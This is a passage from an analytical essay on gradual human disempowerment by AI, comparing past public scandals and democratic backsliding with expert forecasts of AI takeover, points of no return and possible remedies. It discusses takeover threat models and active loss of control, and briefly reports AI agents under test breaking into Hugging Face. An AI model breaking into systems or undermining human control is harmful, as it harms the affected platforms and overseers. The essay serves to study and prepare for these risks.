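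Scandals that took years to emerge are a biased sample, because some faults come to light much faster. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after students received their results. Hundreds of thousands of families had learnt the grades on the same morning, and many knew what teachers had expected. Horizon's victims, by contrast, were scattered over two decades, and each had to argue with the Post Office separately.

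The sample is also biased in the other direction, because inquiries investigate harms that somebody exposed. Harms that remain hidden are missing from the record, and they may include those with the longest delays.

### Losing a democracy by legal steps

A wrong debt harms a particular person, whereas gradual disempowerment would reduce the influence of a whole population. A closer comparison is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens the checks on its own power. A government can do this largely through laws that seem minor or technical. In 2012, for instance, Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which allowed it to replace many senior judges.

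People may notice such steps quickly but still be unable to reverse them for years. In Poland, the Law and Justice party won power in October 2015 and moved to take control of the constitutional court within weeks. Large protests began that December, and the European Commission opened a formal review in January 2016. Voters did not remove the government until October 2023, and its successor then struggled to undo the changes to the courts because the president opposed its efforts.

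*When autocratization is reversed* (Marina Nord and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of declines in democracy since 1900 turned into recoveries. The figure rises to 73% for the last 30 years. About 90% of the recoveries brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher.

Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) reached a much gloomier result in *How democracies prevail*. Once a democracy had begun to decline, only about one in five avoided a complete breakdown. The two findings are compatible because Nord's team also counted countries that recovered after their democracy had collapsed and dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed. Together, the findings suggest that countries seldom stop a decline before democracy breaks down, but often restore it afterwards. Both studies include coups as well as legal erosion, so neither gives a rate for slow, legal losses alone.

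Boese's team also found that democracies with strong courts were more likely to survive. This is encouraging for societies that still have such courts, but it explains why governments that want more power often target judges first.

The record of recovery is good evidence that slow political losses are not usually permanent. However, every country in that record depended on human work, so the recovery rates may not apply to a state that could function without its people's work.

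### If AI did the reporting, auditing and judging

In all three scandals, particular people could show that a public body had wronged them. They had letters that stated a sum of money, so lawyers could add up the damage and ministers could not dismiss it as general discontent. Judges, journalists, members of parliament and others outside the public body could then take up their cause. If AI systems took over most public functions, some of these ways of getting harm recognised would last longer than others.

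Absolute disempowerment would still produce identifiable victims, but relative disempowerment might not. No one notifies a voter that her vote has less effect than her mother's did, and she may be better off than her mother was.

She would also struggle to bring a case. Courts generally require a claimant to have suffered a particular injury, and American federal courts usually refuse to hear a complaint that every citizen shares equally. The law can therefore deal with a wrong done to 555 people more easily than with a loss of influence that affects everyone. Legislators could change this by giving citizens or a public body the right to sue when a government can no longer overrule its automated systems.

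AI could make some kinds of harm much easier to find. A program with access to the Australian tribunal's unpublished rulings could have found within a day that different members kept rejecting the same calculation. Software that compared shortfalls across thousands of Post Office branches might have linked them to particular bugs. Automated reporting and auditing would not by themselves stop a society from recognising harm, as long as the auditors had access to the evidence and did not share the faults of the systems they audited.

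Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper, an auditor, an ombudsman, a tribunal and a court each have a 30% chance of exposing a fault in any year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 83%. If all five rely on the same AI model and therefore catch or miss the same faults, the chance is only 30%. If the model cannot detect that kind of fault, the chance is zero however many years they look.

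Real institutions fall between these extremes, and did before AI. When Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt, he relied on information from the department under investigation, so his report repeated the department's error and gave it more authority. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them, and that a body have the power to audit such decisions. Such a body could catch another Robodebt, but its independence would be doubtful if it bought its AI from the same supplier as the welfare department.

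Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to resist correction, even after people notice a problem. The Post Office and the Australian ministers resisted similarly by attacking their critics, but they eventually lost in courts they did not control. These cases therefore give some support to the idea that powerful organisations will resist correction, but much less to the idea that they will succeed.

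### Public and press attention in 2026

A sudden AI failure can now get a rapid response. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit came about four months after the break-in, whereas the subpostmasters waited well over a decade for theirs. The break-in had a date, a victim and a company to blame, and the agents had left records that investigators could read.

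News coverage that autumn also concentrated on abrupt disaster. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported warnings from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The American broadcaster CBS ran *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* later in September, and in October it covered gradual disempowerment under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The headline shows that an editor expected readers not to know the idea, though this is weaker evidence than a survey. The article still brought the idea to a national audience less than two years after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, which is quick compared with the three scandals. But press coverage is not the same as recognition, and Robodebt continued for nearly three years after filling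 the Australian news for two months.

Many Americans voted to restrict AI's expansion that autumn, though for other reasons. On 3 November, 41 local ballot measures in ten states proposed limits on data centres, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost almost all of them. The news site Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can measure these harms at home and blame them on a particular building.

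Such votes could slow the spread of AI whatever the voters' reasons. But a developer can answer these objections by generating its own clean power, recycling its water or building in another county. Even then, the town's council, bank and newspaper could keep handing their decisions to AI systems that run elsewhere.

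## What experts expect, and over how many years

How long the people of that town would have to change course depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly it spreads. Researchers disagree about both, and about how likely a gradual loss of control is.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey, published in 2021, asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had happened.

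In one scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more came from Christiano's 2019 post, which described a slow failure in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, and a sudden one in which systems that seek influence fail together. The others were war, deliberate misuse and "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

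The same researchers put the chance of any AI catastrophe at a median of about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the two medians gives a probability of about 1% for Christiano's slow failure. This calculation is crude, but it shows roughly how far the higher estimates of recent years are from what this group thought in 2020.

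The 1% also leaves out much of what gradual disempowerment now means. Christiano's slow failure requires AI systems with the wrong goals, so a respondent who expected obedient AI to make people unnecessary would have had to choose "other", as would anyone who thought the list had missed something else. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper more than four years after the survey.

Later surveys do not fill the gap. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, but their answers could refer to a sudden event or a slow one. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reported what foreign policy experts expect by 2035. Almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies are already gaining power relative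 to the public sector. Both statements are closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment, since an expert could agree with them and still expect humans to run those companies.

### Personal estimates and what they count

Two researchers who worry about the slow route have given much higher numbers. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch estimated about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He saw an additional 50% chance that people keep control at first, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out from pollution, exhausted resources or war. He thought most of this second risk would arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

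Critch's two estimates, 35% for an early loss of control and 50% for a slower extinction, add up to 85% because he counts any extinction that follows an early loss of control under the first. If humanity avoids that early loss of control, which he gives a 65% chance, his estimates imply about a 77% chance (50/65) that it slowly dies out anyway.

He expects this partly because some people would accept it. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps up to 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction to achieve other goals. AI that obeyed such people would not protect anyone else. But people who say this in conversation may not act on it, and a small minority would have to prevail over everyone who wants to live. One reader pointed out that opponents of extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task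 might be convincing them that it was coming.

Another reader objected that any AI powerful enough to replace the whole human economy would probably kill people in some faster way first. Critch agreed for extinctions that finish within ten years. The slow route he describes takes longer, so it could happen only if very capable AI existed for one or two decades without a takeover.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud put the probability that by 2100 "almost everything that I value has been destroyed" at 70–80%. This figure covers both acute and gradual disempowerment; Wiblin had asked him to divide it between the two, but he gave only the total. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which people go some way towards gradual disempowerment, then fail at alignment or lose control in a much faster takeover.

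Most of his estimate also depends on his values. He expects competition to replace humans with something more competitive, and he would call that doom even if the successors were fairly interesting. He said his estimate would be only 5–10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition was valuable in itself.

Christiano, who wrote the slow scenario in the 2020 survey, now gives estimates for a much shorter period. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

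| Who and when | Estimate | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | Extinction after people lose control of an early AGI system | Mostly decided by 2030 |
| Critch, 2024 | A further 50% | Extinction after people gradually cede control | Mostly decided between 2030 and 2040 |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | Destruction of almost everything he values, by any route | By 2100 |
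| Christiano, 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | Within a year |

These figures describe different events, so it makes no sense to average them. None of them gives the probability that people permanently lose their influence but survive in comfort, which would be the hardest case to recognise. Davidson comes closer by guessing that losing power to obedient AI is about ten times less likely than the alternatives, but this is a ratio, not a probability. 80,000 Hours give no figure, partly because they find these scenarios hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

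### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared scientific assessment of such risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on it. The first edition (2025) distinguished active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or that people have no incentive to oversee. The report noted that researchers had paid most attention to the active kind.

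The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also devotes its section on loss of control to active scenarios. It defines passive loss of control in a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. The writing group could hardly have overlooked the idea, since it included Duvenaud, Kasirzadeh, Davidson and Raymond Douglas, another of Kulveit's co-authors. The editors had narrowed the whole report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the footnote may reflect how they divided up the chapters more than how likely they thought a passive loss was.

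Bengio and colleagues describe wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some experts dismiss the worst outcomes because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. That is a reasonable objection to active scenarios, in which an AI system must be both able and inclined to undermine control. It applies less well to passive loss of control, because monitoring might find every system working as intended.

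*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the slow route more prominence. It cites Kulveit and colleagues in its main discussion of loss of control, and recommends research into how AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It does not estimate how likely this is.

### Whether it would take decades

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster than Critch did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

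Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
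|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of the methods behind them rely on the same few months of data, much of it from one company. If METR has misjudged the speed-up, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

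The group's forecasts have also moved considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this figure to 75%. That spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. The group has openly acknowledged these errors, which went in both directions.

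Others find a fast outcome plausible but less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

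If the AI Futures Project is right, misaligned AI might take over before gradual disempowerment has time to matter. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If developers solve alignment, people might instead use trustworthy AI to work out how to stay in charge.

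Human control could also still erode gradually, but over a few years. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course even on a fast timeline, and he lists the point of no return separately from the time when everyone can see that AI is in charge. The usual ways of correcting mistakes would not speed up to match. Most legislatures face elections every four or five years, and in the Horizon, Robodebt and Dutch scandals, official recognition came between about 3 and 19 years after a public warning. A three-year delay would take up less than a tenth of a forty-year decline but most of a four-year one.

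The timing also depends on how fast the economy grows. Duvenaud thinks people might live well for a long time, until the machine economy has grown so large that it competes with them for land or energy. He imagines an economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. Growing a thousandfold would take about 234 years at 3% a year, about 42 years at 18%, the rate in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, and about 10 years if the economy doubled every year.

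### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Diffusion can be slow even if methods improve very quickly. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff.

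Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, because businesses will not want systems they cannot control. This contradicts Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to remove human supervisors.

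Data on AI's adoption and its effects on employment offers some support to both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, which seems to count against a slow change. But researchers in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. These findings might reflect the early years of a slow change, but a fast one could begin the same way.

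The two camps are mostly predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, using evidence from inside AI companies, where staff adopt new tools within days. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about how quickly hospitals, factories and government offices adopt AI. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 while a typical benefits office still took fifteen years to hand over its decisions. In that case, very capable AI would exist for most of the gradual loss of human control, and people could use its help if they could trust it. A takeover by such AI would not require widespread adoption. The two forecasts conflict more directly if such AI can also speed up its own adoption, for example by designing robots or founding firms that have no old habits to change.

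If AI spreads slowly, people have more time to notice and repair mistakes, but also more time to retire, forget how the work was done and get used to the new arrangement. Disempowerment would be most gradual on Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline, which also gives laws and unions the best chance of keeping up.

### Why agreement would prove little

Even if nearly all experts agreed on how likely gradual disempowerment is, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Weather forecasters become reliable because they learn every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. No one has seen a society stop needing people, so no one has had a forecast about it corrected, and Duvenaud's estimate cannot be fully checked until 2100. The AI Futures Project could discover its mistakes within months because it was forecasting something that companies measure.

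Experts also share sources and assumptions. If *n* people make equally large errors and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 75 experts and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. A correlation that high is not far-fetched when most of the experts have read the same few papers. Many forecasters changed their minds in November 2026 in response to a single METR report.

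Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed people who had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they leaned slightly towards the dangers in their own field. Those in policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI that pursues the wrong goals. Gradual disempowerment is largely a question about states, markets and cultures, yet many of the people who have given numerical estimates for it are computer scientists. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur on these subjects and hopes to provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing better.

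He also described two projects that might make forecasts easier to check. Deger Turan, one of Kulveit's co-authors and the head of the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on an index of gradual disempowerment, which would give forecasters something to predict over a year or two. Duvenaud himself is helping to train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930. Researchers can ask such a model for the headlines of 1940, score its answers, and use whatever method works best to forecast the 2030s. This would test forecasting skill, but only on headlines from a world that depended on human work.

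## What a slow loss of control means for watching a single period

Researchers and governments have to divide their effort between sudden and slow dangers long before anyone can forecast either reliably. If nearly all the danger falls within a critical window, they should concentrate on getting through it and leave the rest until later.

### The case for responding later

The main reason to deal with takeover first is that it leaves no second chance. Davidson argues that by the time people see an AI takeover coming, or a coup by people who control powerful AI, it may be too late to respond. Whoever is behind it will also work hard to defeat any resistance. People therefore have to prepare before any clear sign of danger.

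Davidson expects a gradual problem to be easier to handle, because researchers could watch it develop, find out which parts of the theory are right, and use much better AI to respond. If it got so bad that everyone was losing power, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to fix it. People who work on the problem today have none of these advantages, and much of their work may turn out to be useless.

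In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a broader version of this argument, which concludes that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. On this view, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems. They accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little point in paying more people to search for drugs by hand.

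They reject it as a general rule because some opportunities will close before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China could agree today that whichever wins the race will share the benefits, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much.

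Most of their examples concern coups, weapons and space, but opportunities to prevent gradual disempowerment could close in the same way. For instance, strikes would lose their force once employers no longer needed the strikers' work.

Davidson's plan also assumes that people will be at least as able to act later as they are now. Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. Better AI would help with sensing and deciding. It might also help people intervene, for instance by training new officials or rewriting a complicated system so that people can understand it. But a government could have an excellent plan and still lack the money or political support to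 carry it out.

Bostrom warns that near-term choices may determine an outcome that unfolds slowly, which is another reason not to wait. But he was writing about evolution among posthumans and a race to colonise space, so his warning is not evidence that ordinary delegation to AI works the same way.

### Two illustrations

In an example with invented numbers, a society faces a 5% chance of an AI takeover each year during a critical window of three years. The chance of a takeover at some point in the window is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The society also has a 0.5% chance each year, for forty years, of passing the point of no return through gradual delegation. The chance of this happening at some point in the forty years is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If people stopped being vigilant when the window closed, they would miss the larger part of the risk.

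The slow risk and the window's risk are close in size. If the forty years begin only after the window has closed, society has to survive the window first, so the slow risk contributes about 16 percentage points to the total. At 0.4% a year instead of 0.5%, it would contribute less than the window does. Davidson would also deny that the slow risk stays constant, since he expects trustworthy AI to reduce it. If AI help ended the slow risk after ten years, it would total only about 5%.

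With the same numbers, halving the yearly risk during the window would prevent about 7 percentage points of risk in three years. Halving the slow risk would prevent nearly 9 points, but people would have to keep up the work for forty years. It would therefore be reasonable to work much harder during the window, but not to stop when it ends.

In the second illustration, the cost of restoring human control starts at 1 and doubles every five years, as experienced staff retire and more services come to depend on the same AI systems. Society can spend at most 16. The cost reaches that limit in year 20, which is therefore the point of no return.

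If delegation also weakens society's ability to pay for and organise a repair, the date comes sooner. Suppose that what society can afford halves every ten years. The two quantities then meet when

2^(*t*/5) = 16 × 2^(−*t*/10),

which gives *t* = 13.3, so the point of no return comes at about year 13. An alarm in year 25 is late in both cases. But if AI makes society better at repairs, as Davidson hopes, and what it can afford doubles every ten years, the point of no return moves to year 40.

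| Year | Cost of restoring control | Affordable if capacity stays the same | Affordable if capacity halves every ten years | Affordable if capacity doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 25 | 32 | 16 | 2.8 | 91 |
| 40 | 256 | 16 | 1 | 256 |

In year 25, restoring control requires twice the capacity society has if that capacity has stayed the same, and about eleven times the capacity it has if that capacity has been shrinking. If its capacity has been growing, society has almost three times what it needs. The disagreement about responding later is therefore largely about whether AI will strengthen or weaken people's ability to take functions back.

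A larger emergency fund would not help much. If capacity is constant over time, setting it at 32 instead of 16 postpones the point of no return by only five years. Slowing the growth of dependence, so that the cost doubles every ten years instead of every five, postpones it by twenty years.

### A decisive moment that nobody sees

Nothing noticeable happens in year 20 of the second illustration. Benefits arrive on time and elections go ahead, but restoring human control now requires slightly more than society can manage. That year is as decisive as a takeover if a decisive moment is one after which people can no longer change the outcome.

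Even the date of a takeover may be hidden in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before obvious milestones, such as the release of superhuman AI or a doubling of world output in four years. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he added that people would probably lose influence over the future gradually, over an extended period rather than on a single day, and that this was reasonably likely to happen before economic growth noticeably sped up.

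On this account, the two views are closer than they look. Both are concerned with a point of no return that people might pass without knowing it. If early choices determine a slow outcome, that point could even fall inside the critical window, decades before anyone suffers from it. People watching the window would then be alert at the right time but might be looking for the wrong thing, such as AI systems disobeying orders, while a legislature passed a law that let AI-run companies with no human owner hold property.

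A slow loss of control may not have one decisive moment. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at several levels, and that one group can keep it while another loses it. A country might pass the point of no return for its benefits system in year 15 and for its army in year 30, and never pass it for its courts. Voters could lose the ability to restore their influence long before ministers do. Choosing one of these dates as the moment when humanity lost control would be arbitrary.

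The date also depends on what people do beforehand. In the second illustration, it ranges from year 13 to year 40 depending on what happens to society's capacity, so nobody in year 5 could work out the date by studying the AI systems alone. People would do better to keep the effort needed to restore control well below what society can manage than to try to identify the last safe year.

### Remedies that do not wait for an alarm

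Several remedies could start before any alarm, though all of them have costs and give someone a reason to evade them.

| Remedy | Does it work without an alarm? | Main cost | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing measurement | It can raise an alarm but does nothing more by itself | Regular tests and independent staff | Drop or redefine awkward figures |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Yes, if action follows automatically | Giving up useful AI, sometimes after a false alarm | Raise the threshold |
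| Mandatory human roles | Yes | Slower and sometimes worse decisions | Approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Expiry dates on delegated authority | Yes | Repeated reviews and a working alternative | Renew without a real review |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Yes, once in force | Less investment in AI | Move profits abroad or relabel them |
| AI delegates that represent individuals | Partly | Computing power for everyone | Buy a more powerful delegate |

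Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures including measurement, human oversight, taxes and AI delegates. They regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. In Sahoo's simulation, standard remedies such as ways to contest AI decisions only delay the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35. The model rules out any recovery, so this result is not evidence that such remedies fail. Even if the figures were right, an extra decade could be very valuable if AI was getting better at helping people repair the damage.

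Sahoo's more convincing point is that many remedies depend on the abilities that people are losing. Auditors need expertise, and citizens who challenge a decision need an institution with the authority to hear them. These remedies may no longer work by the time people most need them.

A government that wants to measure how much control people have must first decide what to count. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent. An index could also stay the same while influence passed from millions of voters to a few hundred executives, so officials would have to publish figures for different groups as well as a total.

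Good figures may not lead to action. A comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that institutions capable of oversight can still fail at it. They may respond slowly to a failure they have correctly identified, or refuse to respond for fear of legal liability. The Post Office is a clear example.

A threshold agreed in advance leaves officials less room to delay. For example, Parliament could decide now to bar an agency from delegating any more decisions once the cost of restoring human control reaches 4. In the second illustration, the cost reaches 4 in year 10. If society's capacity was shrinking, it would still have about three years to act before the point of no return. But the Australian government took roughly that long after the first public warnings to concede that Robodebt was unlawful.

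Kasirzadeh suggests using risk assessments, historical precedents and expert opinion to set critical thresholds for AI's social risks, and updating them regularly. Regular updates let governments use better evidence, but also let them loosen a threshold instead of obeying it. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined its legal limit on federal debt dozens of times since 1960, because obeying it would have been too painful. A law could make thresholds easy to tighten but require a large majority to loosen them, though this could lock in a threshold that turned out to be too strict.

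Thresholds that bind rival countries would be harder still, because each would want proof that the others were complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors solved a similar problem under a nuclear treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from the outside, but only one was illegal, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test can show how an AI system will behave. Inspectors might find it easier to check whether people still hold certain jobs, but they could not easily tell whether those people made the decisions.

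**Mandatory human roles.** Sahoo proposes that people should always deliberate over some high-impact decisions, even if AI would decide them better, because institutions lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. But if AI is better at spotting tumours, requiring doctors to diagnose some patients without it will delay some of those patients' diagnoses. Davidson's objection to refusing help from trustworthy AI is strongest in cases like this. Mandatory roles are easier to justify where people need to keep the power to choose the goals, or where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it.

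An employer can obey such a rule without giving anyone real control. If an official must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and she will probably accept nearly all of them. It would be better to have staff decide fewer cases from scratch. Suppose a benefits office receives a million claims a year and its staff decide 2% of them without AI. At two hours per claim, this takes about 25 full-time staff, compared with about 1,250 to decide every claim. The 25 could not run the service in an emergency, but they would know how to do the work and could train others.

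If an agency's authority to use AI for certain decisions expires after five years, a legislature has to vote to continue the arrangement, whereas without an expiry date someone has to win a vote to stop it. This is useful against a slow problem because the review happens even if no one has raised an alarm.

Legislators may still renew the authority out of habit. The US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020. Legislators would be under more pressure to renew the authority of an AI system that paid millions of pensions, since the alternative might be to stop the payments. A law could require the agency to run the service without AI for a week before each renewal. This would be expensive, and an agency that kept failing the test would ask for an exemption, but the failures would show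 legislators that they could no longer end the AI's authority without disrupting payments.

Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Limits on AI should not expire in the same way, because a temporary ban on autonomous weapons could lapse just when governments are most tempted to use them.

A tax on AI revenue could slow the replacement of workers by making AI more expensive, and could fund incomes for people who lose their jobs. One of Kulveit's co-authors warned Davidson that taxing machines would be about as hard as taxing corporations. AI systems could organise themselves into complicated legal structures that make it hard to tell consumption from investment, or wages from trade.

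A tax would also make people depend on the state to keep paying them. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. They would then have an income without needing the government to approve new payments every year. The government would still have to protect their property, but taking people's savings is usually harder than cutting next year's benefits.

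Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and thinks people's influence depends more on what they could do if governments ignored them, such as refusing to work. If he is right, a tax on AI could prevent absolute disempowerment but would do much less about relative disempowerment.

Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI delegate to represent their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. The delegate could read every proposed law and warn its owner about the ones that would harm her, so she would not have to wait for a newspaper to report on them.

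Kulveit supports giving people personal AI representatives but argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this is not enough, because companies and states will have them too. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, since both sides rely on human brains. If she uses a cheap AI model and the company uses an expensive one with far more computing power, she will probably lose. A company can also design its AI systems to work together, while millions of personal representatives would have different and often conflicting goals.

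One reader replied that delegates with shared values could coordinate much better than people do. This seems plausible for groups with a clear common interest, such as tenants of the same landlord. Another reader proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI, along with a ban on private competition between AI systems. But this requires a government that already wants to protect its citizens' influence. Kulveit similarly concludes that individuals need something like a state that aims to empower them. Delegates might help citizens keep such a state, but they could not easily replace one that no longer responded to its citizens.

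### Where the two views agree and compete

Some precautions would help against both sudden and slow dangers. If hospitals and power grids can run without AI, a hostile AI system has less leverage over them, and people can more easily take back work they have long delegated to AI. Truthful AI advisers could warn of a takeover plot as well as a slow loss of influence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend improving decision-making in general, partly because this would also help with dangers that nobody has foreseen. They suggest AI tools that check claims in real time, make forecasts and keep politicians well informed. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if, for example, the US president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution. A good policy on this could help prevent a coup, and it would also help settle whether a government's AI serves the law,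 the institution or one person, a question central to Kulveit's disagreement with Davidson.

The two views conflict in other areas. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to remove procurement rules and other obstacles that might prevent officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. Sahoo wants governments to be deliberately slow and accept some inefficiency. An AI adviser could make a capable minister better at her job, but her successor might never learn to do the job without it. Buying one could therefore increase a government's capacity at first and reduce it later.

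Wide access to powerful AI would give more people a capable AI to act for them and make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else, but it would also make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access with restrictions on abilities such as designing biological weapons. Governments might be tempted to extend these restrictions to anything that could help citizens organise against the government.

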